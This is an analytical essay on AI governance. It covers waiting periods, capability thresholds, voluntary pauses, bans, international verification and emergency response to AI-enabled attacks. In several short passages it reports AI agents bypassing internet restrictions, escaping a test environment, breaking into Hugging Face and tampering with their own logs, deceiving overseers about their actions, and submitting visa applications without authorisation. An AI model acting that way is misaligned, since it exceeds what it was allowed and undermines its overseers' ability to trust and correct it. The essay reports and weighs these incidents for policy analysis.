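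If five companies each submitted a new version every two months, the testers would receive 30 a year. Two or three would be under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and about five if each took 60. A well-funded agency could handle that many. But if models were released automatically when a deadline passed, an administration that disliked the law could defeat it by not hiring testers. Without a deadline, the administration could block a company it disliked by never finishing the review. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for test results and provides no new money.

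Drug regulation offers a partial model for testing AI before use. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that let the regulator hire more reviewers, who in return work to target dates. Approvals became faster, but Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the regulator disputed their data. An AI law could use fees to pay for staff and let a tester extend a review once, with published reasons, instead of treating a missed deadline as approval.

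### Small developers and open weights

A $2 million evaluation, for example, would be trivial for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research but could ruin a start-up. Anthropic's framework avoids this by exempting companies below its revenue and spending thresholds. However, a small company could stay below those thresholds and still obtain enough computing power for one dangerous model. The objection that approval rules entrench the largest companies therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the threshold.

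The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not exempt small companies. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A ten-person firm that adapted a large open-weight model for hospitals could face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day as OpenAI.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate for another reason. Anthropic's test determines whether a model is dangerous with its safeguards working, but anyone who downloads a model can remove many of those safeguards with some extra training, and no agency can recall the copies. A regulator would have to test such a model as if it had no safeguards, so an open model might fail at a level of ability where a closed one passes. This would reflect the difference in risk, but blocking open models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face needed an open Chinese model to investigate its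 own break-in, and American law couldn't have kept that model from attackers.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A third attempt, a House draft from June 2026, would for three years override state laws on how companies build models, but let states regulate how people use them. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its safety rules could replace those of California, New York and Illinois.

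The case for a single regime is stronger for blocking than for reporting. A company can easily send similar reports to several states, but it can't easily release a model in 40 states and withhold it in ten. If ten states each ran an approval process that wrongly blocked 2% of safe models, and their mistakes were independent, at least one state would block about 18% of safe models. This is hypothetical for now, because the state frontier laws require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but not approval before release.

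Overriding state laws would therefore trade existing duties for a federal power that may turn out to be weak. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but its plan would not let CAISI block anything. In June Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The October draft would have overridden some of them in return for the narrow power to sue. Cimino defended the principle of overriding state laws by citing the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the federal government control over nuclear safety. However, nuclear power plants in the United States need a federal licence to operate, and the draft proposed nothing comparable for AI. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft's language.

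Amodei now wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and Congress may be moving the same way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. His support matters because the new majority still needs Republican votes in the Senate, and Republicans who want to limit state regulation have little reason to accept a federal minimum unless they get something in return.

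## Waiting periods, pauses and bans

A company whose models pass every test could still build new ones faster than anyone can study them, so some proposals aim to slow development. The mildest would make companies wait a few weeks between models, and the most severe would ban some kinds of AI.

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants Congress to make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up. The wait would slow the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research, and give people time to examine a model before it helped build its successor.

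Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. According to Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*, staff can still use the new model for safety work during that time, once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. The wait does not determine when the model is released to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that 14 days is far shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

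Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model with help from the previous one. Without a waiting period, it produces about three generations a year.

| Wait | Generations a year if work on the successor stops | Generations a year if staff carry on with the older model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The last column shows the delay if research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the older one. Sixty days of work with the older model would then equal 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays the successor by only 20 days. This column is more realistic because the restriction applies to the new model and not to the research.

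The rule would have little effect at today's pace of AI research but would do much more to slow an intelligence explosion. If each new model made research ten times as fast, 60 days of work with the older model would achieve only as much as six days with the new one, so the company would lose the other 54. The wait would also limit a company to about six model generations a year, plus whatever it could do with older models, however fast its newest AI worked.

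A company could get around the waiting period by releasing a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by using a half-trained copy for research before the period began. It could also run small experiments during the wait and have the results ready for the new model on the first permitted day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic's announcement, adds that the company itself decides which work counts as safety work. An evaluator inside the company could check logs of which model handled which request, but would still have to judge what each request was for.

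Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could impose a pause on any company it disliked. Congress could prevent this by limiting the number of extensions and letting companies appeal to a court.

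The idea of a speed limit is older than Amodei's essay. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested that companies write one into their safety policies and have a responsible outsider approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a stricter rule, that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what would count as meaningful approval. A waiting period avoids that question, since a date is easier to check than the quality of someone's judgment, but it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time well.

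### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold halts development once AI reaches a certain level of ability, however long that takes. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on such limits and measure them partly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tokenizer splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If the model narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 10, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

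Small changes in this number have accompanied large changes in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model, which began to answer mathematical questions that people had failed to solve. These scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants companies to adopt.

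Under the OpenAI chief scientist's proposal, companies would stay within a first limit until their ability to monitor AI reached some milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

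Perplexity's biggest flaw is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then teach the model to reason and use tools, which can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity score. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same although nearly three years separated them. METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models grew roughly 50-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress that followed.

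Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they use different tokenizers. Suppose two equally good models process the same passage, each with a total uncertainty of 200 units. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which would give both models the same score.

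OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't easily check them. Microsoft did get permission to use the same test and scored 0.819, which suggests that companies can compare models if they share data. But a company close to a legal limit would have a reason to score badly. It could, for example, leave some code out of its training data, and a test based on code would then understate the model's other abilities. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges several of the measure's weaknesses and wants to combine it with other measurements.

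Amodei would rather set thresholds for a model's abilities than cap computing power. According to AP, he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass such thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Tests of abilities such as hacking come closest to measuring the danger, though they can miss some abilities. A compute cap is easier to check but goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Zvi complains that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but hasn't named one to replace perplexity.

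Clymer and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, define a threshold for automated research that doesn't depend on any test. By their definition, a company has automated most of its research if losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This avoids having to count tasks, but no regulator could run the experiment needed to check whether a company had crossed the threshold. The researchers describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action.

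OpenAI's leaders have since called in general terms for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. In an essay of 30 November, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that, unlike Amodei, they don't say who would enforce the limits.

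### What companies halted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work without a law requiring it.

| Company and date | What it halted | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
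| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear | Work on other models |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Plans for new models on the same base |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller experiments |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models |

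Safety problems prompted all of OpenAI's decisions. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* links the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra could be dangerously good at hacking. In September, an agent bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission.

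Webtekno could not establish whether the September pause had ended. OpenAI's November perplexity figures included GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model, so the company has probably resumed some of the work, although it may have pretrained those models before the pause. Voluntary pauses in general have this weakness, because a company can end one without telling anyone, even if it announced the pause prominently.

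Anthropic says that no incident caused its delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than this, since it can prepare experiments in the meantime and make up some of the time later.

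The delay did free people for safety work. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to security and monitoring, and Amodei says the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He had asked what anyone would have done with the extra time from the pause proposed in 2023, and this work is a partial answer. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic said how many of the problems were serious.

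Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company can verify this, though it accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check the schedule, so it goes too far to say that no outsider could ever audit it. But Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start pretraining. According to Zvi, Anthropic's prospectus also states that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

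Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious objection to unilateral pauses, but it also nearly always excuses Anthropic from pausing, since by Amodei's account big leads are rare. The November delay shows that Anthropic is willing to slow down a little on its own if it can choose when and for how long.

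If AI companies slowed down together, none would have to go first, but an agreement among competitors to delay products could violate antitrust law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption so that companies can negotiate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Rivals still have strong reasons not to slow down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

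### Bans and moratoriums

Senator Bernie Sanders intends to reintroduce a bill in January 2027 that would ban the development of superintelligent AI. International Business Times' *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that the bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until safety regulations exist. Sanders concedes that the optimists may be right, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry". Because Congress has struggled for years to agree on any safety regulations, the pause could last much longer than its supporters expect. Justifying a pause would also take far more evidence than justifying a reporting duty, because its downsides are so much greater.

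The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban that would end only once there is broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both conditions are demanding, and the statement doesn't specify how to measure them. But it is a short petition, and leaving out such details helped people who disagree about much else to sign it.

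ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, makes a more detailed case for prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control an AI system more capable than humanity, and proposes to prevent anyone from building one for 20 years. Because a ban on superintelligence has to be enforced before superintelligence exists, the plan would also prohibit some of the steps towards it, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment.

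Banning these earlier steps makes the rule easier to enforce but also much broader. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic's models already do part of its research. A strict version would affect companies' current work, so its supporters can't present it as affecting only distant technology.

*AI breakout time* describes several ways to define an enforceable pause. A government could freeze each company at its present level, let slower companies catch up with the leader and then stop, ban a particular dangerous ability, or limit how many AI chips any organisation may hold. The title comes from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb if it abandoned an agreement.

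A chip limit lengthens the equivalent period for AI. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10^27 operations to train, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a 2022 Nvidia H100. A violator would need about nine and a half months with 100,000 chips, or almost eight years with 10,000. If better methods halved the number of operations, both times would halve, so the limit would have to tighten as methods improved.

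Some campaigners have gone to court instead. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that people could keep using existing models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the dangers of AI and alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems.

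This law requires private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits to show that they lost money or property, although California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count the resources it spent responding to a threat. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge to stop an entire line of research because of harm that mostly hasn't happened. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, so other American companies and foreign developers could continue the research.

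Narrower requests may be more likely to succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court could appoint an expert to supervise the first order. The second is conditional, but in practice it might ban self-improving models, because nobody can currently ensure that they are aligned.

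### China and the problem of checking

Amodei's main objection to a pause is that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait with no work in the meantime would slow American companies to two-thirds of their former pace. If Chinese developers kept their pace, they would close that lead in 18 to 36 months. They would close it in 6 to 12 months under a complete pause, and in roughly five to ten years under a 14-day wait. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against a short waiting period.

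These figures also assume that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without a leader to follow. Zvi doubts this. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Chinese companies would be unlikely to push far beyond the frontier if they reached it. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter chip controls and backs three bills for this purpose, but the controls could make China less willing to negotiate.

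An international limit would need a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Plans for a global halt usually start with a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify how they are used. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the supply of chips as an important source of leverage. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Large data centers also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

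Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A data center might be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and training by reinforcement learning looks a lot like answering questions because the model generates huge numbers of answers as it learns. Inspectors could demand logs from the chips, but companies and governments would fear espionage. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to detect, since a small team can find one with modest equipment.

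The limits that target the danger most precisely are thus the hardest for a rival country to verify. Foreign inspectors could count chips with reasonable confidence. But to enforce a waiting period, they would have to know which model had helped with which piece of research, which would require access to a competitor's most valuable secrets. Amodei compares an international speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and he considers it barely possible. In the 1970s, each side checked the other's compliance with the first SALT agreement largely by photographing missile silos from satellites. Satellite photos of a data center wouldn't show which model is running inside.

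The United States and China have taken a smaller first step. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could help persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered an attack if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident.

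Researchers have found more common ground. Clymer and colleagues, who include scientists at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, based their recommendations on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They agreed that developers should quickly tell their own governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and should secure their models against theft. Either country could adopt both measures without inspecting the other. But the workshop doesn't show that the Chinese government would accept them.

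The United States could also act before any treaty exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be best to start with domestic rules, whereas the group's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put international coordination first. An American law would give negotiators a working example, and it would apply to the companies currently in the lead. But the United States would lose some bargaining power, because China would have less reason to offer anything in return for a slowdown that had already happened.

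### The case against slowing

Delay would lead to more deaths if it postponed medical advances. IFP, the think tank that made the low-regret recommendations, takes this concern seriously and proposes slowing only the automated research that poses severe risks. Once such research passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models and building applications with them. Hospitals might get useful AI sooner under such a policy. A waiting period need not delay hospitals' access much either, because it restricts what a new model may do inside the company that built it and doesn't have to restrict customers' use.

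This reply works less well for long pauses. Some discoveries may need models that don't exist yet, and redirecting chips to current models would not produce those discoveries. The harm depends on how long a pause lasts, which is a good reason to prefer a pause with an end date to one that ends only when scientists reach a consensus.

Another danger is a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a ban on large training runs, they could then train models far more capable than any that people had studied. With twice as many chips and methods twice as efficient, for instance, the first run after the ban could be effectively four times as large as those before it. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits would reduce the jump, because companies would have to meet a safety milestone before each step.

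A strict ban would also give people a reason to work in secret. Governments might exempt their own military programmes, and a company could move researchers to a country without the ban. Large training runs would be fairly easy to find at first, but harder as training became more efficient. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that frontier companies already keep their best models private, and that inspections would reveal more than outsiders see today. That reply depends on the inspections happening, so a government that wanted the option of a ban would have to start tracking chips and training inspectors well before it needed them.

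A call to slow down is not always a call to stop, though critics sometimes argue as if it were. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI cited in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, understands the employees behind the July letter to want a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be fast. A 60-day wait that cut the number of model generations from 3.0 to 2.6 a year would fit that description. At that pace, a company would take about 14 months to produce what it now produces in a year.

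## Emergency plans, emergency powers and defences against attack

Developing future models more slowly would not stop an attack that uses an existing one. On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected someone trying to get into its systems. It shut down a range of online services as a precaution, and several were still down two days later, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The department says it kept paying pensions and benefits as normal.

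Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham then said the government was "confirming" it, while Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested it. The government has not named a suspect or said whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack alone. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary hacking scripts are also fast. But the claim is plausible, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Those attacks used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent.

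Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also promises to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill might not cover the DWP, because ministers have promised only to review whether its rules should apply to government services. After several delays, ministers planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

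Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" next year, under which people could always step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check their work. The day before he spoke, UK AISI had warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it said it was "highly uncertain", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The compact might help with that danger, but it would do less to protect departments such as the DWP from attackers using existing AI tools. The government admitted in January that it could not meet its target of securing all public bodies against known vulnerabilities by 2030.

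### What a government would do on the day

Burnham said that officials had followed "a well-rehearsed plan". In any such emergency, a government has to detect the problem, decide who is in charge, contain the damage, keep services running and inform the public. The DWP could contain the attack on it by disconnecting its own computers. Containing the damage is harder when its source is an AI system that a company owns or that nobody controls.

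In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and developers had no common way to recognise a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Firewalls and malware scanners might not contain an AI system, especially if it had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that companies practise regularly, and safe channels for employees to report dangers.

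A threshold matters because people lose time without one. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants who had no clear triggers "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level scale. Sporadic incidents in real use belong at level 2. Signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. OpenAI's agents showed two signs of level 4 when they broke into Hugging Face and tampered with their own logs, although this happened in a test. If a plan attached an action to each level, an official could use such a scale to decide whom to alert.

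GovAI asks governments to write separate plans for major cyber and biological incidents, labour disruption, geopolitical instability and loss of control. It also wants them to agree on procedures with data centre operators, including an option to pause particular AI research workloads. This is better than cutting power to a whole building, which may also host hospital records. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written a lot about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it happens.

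Existing plans mostly deal with cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive puts the FBI in charge of investigating a major cyberattack on the United States, while the cybersecurity agency CISA helps victims and the intelligence director's office supplies intelligence. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CISA to add AI to its response playbooks, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had authority to do what. In June 2025, EU governments adopted a blueprint for managing large cyber crises. Chinese President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI in April 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

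### An attack on bank payments

In a letter the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote that AI agents have already got into customers' bank accounts without the banks' authorisation. They said a bank sometimes can't tell whether the customer or a criminal sent the agent.

Suppose that one Friday afternoon, thousands of agents start moving money out of accounts at four large American banks.

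| Step | Who would act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Each bank, then its regulator | A reliable way to tell a customer's agent from an attacker's |
| Decide who leads | The FBI for the investigation, CISA for repairs, the Treasury for the banks | An agency clearly in charge of dealing with the AI company |
| Contain | The banks, the AI company and cloud providers | A clear power to order a model shut off |
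| Keep payments going | The banks and the Federal Reserve | A substitute if several large banks stop at once |
| Inform the public | The Treasury, regulators and the White House | A spokesperson whom both parties trust |

At first, each bank would see only its own losses. American banks have up to 36 hours to notify their federal regulator once they determine that a serious incident has occurred, so a regulator might not hear until early Sunday about an attack a bank recognised on Friday afternoon. EU rules give banks four hours once they classify an incident as major. Banks also warn one another through an industry group, which would probably be faster.

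The banks could block every agent they found suspicious. If a million customers used agents to pay their bills and attackers controlled 10,000 accounts, a filter that caught 95% of the attackers' accounts and wrongly stopped 2% of the customers' accounts would block 9,500 attackers' accounts and about 20,000 customers' accounts. About two-thirds of the blocked accounts would belong to innocent people, and 500 thefts would continue.

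If the attackers were running their agents on an AI company's servers, the company could cut them off. Officials would need to know whom to call there at any hour. CAISI works with the developers but can't give them orders. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer couldn't cut them off. If the servers were in China, officials could try the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

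If one bank stops making payments, others that were expecting its money can get into trouble too. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated that disabling any one of the five most active American banks would disrupt 38% of the network on average. The president can close most large banks in an emergency under a 1933 law, but has no equally clear legal power to shut down an AI model.

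Public statements could make matters worse by prompting people to withdraw their money. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Officials would have to say quickly which accounts were safe and how victims would get their money back. Many people would probably doubt them, because their account of the November outages was met with disbelief.

### The Super Intelligence Force

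President Trump's Super Intelligence Force would be an obvious candidate to coordinate the response. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, so its recommendations are due around 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

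Their job is mostly to review and recommend. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter directs them to examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and to propose ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That wording discourages them from asking for a new shutdown power, even if they conclude the government needs one.

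The force has done a few concrete things:

- It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models.
- Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the White House Accord.
- The leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

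New laws and rules did not come up at the first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes the new task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. That task force would be useful in the bank scenario, but less so if an AI agent had acted without anyone's instructions.

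Cantwell and Rounds want the force to do more, and have asked it for a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets measurable milestones and specifies the money and legal authority required. The bank scenario lacked these items. A bipartisan request for something so basic in mid-November is good evidence that no such plan existed, at least in public.

### What declaring a national emergency would do

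Senator Sanders has called AI a national emergency, but under American law only the president can declare one. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration only activates powers in other laws, and the president must name the ones he intends to use. There are more than a hundred such powers, ranging from military construction to sanctions. Declaring an emergency over AI would not by itself halt any training run, create a regulator or give CAISI more staff.

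Several laws, some of which need no declaration, come closer to what officials would want.

| Law | What it allows | Why it might not stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve foreigners, when a threat comes largely from abroad | An American company may be running its own model at home |
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, directing supplies and demanding information | Congress wrote it mainly to secure production, not to stop it |
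| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war | An accident isn't a threat of war, and no court has decided whether a data center counts |
| Export controls | Keeping foreigners away from a model, as with Fable 5 | The company's American staff can continue to use it |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Temporary regulations when an event threatens serious harm, including disruption of the money supply | British regulations can't easily reach servers abroad |
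| EU AI Act | Ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | The company can keep running it elsewhere |

The Defense Production Act would be more useful for helping defenders than for shutting anything down. Officials could use it to reserve computing power for banks searching their systems for intruders. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers to report their largest training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

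In a case like the bank attack, an AI company would probably cut off the attackers voluntarily. The missing power therefore matters most when a company disputes the danger or when its own agents are causing the harm. The emergency order in the proposed FRONTIER Act would provide part of that power. A good law would also make officials try the narrowest step first. They might order a company to disable certain accounts, then the model, and only then ask a data center operator to stop the machines.

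### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

President Roosevelt declared a national emergency and closed the banks in March 1933. The banks began to reopen within about a week, but the declaration was still in force in 1973, when a Senate committee discovered it along with three other forgotten emergencies. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act.

The act hasn't solved the problem. A declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice, and presidents of both parties have kept a 1979 emergency over Iran going for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. Trump did so in 2019, after both chambers voted to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

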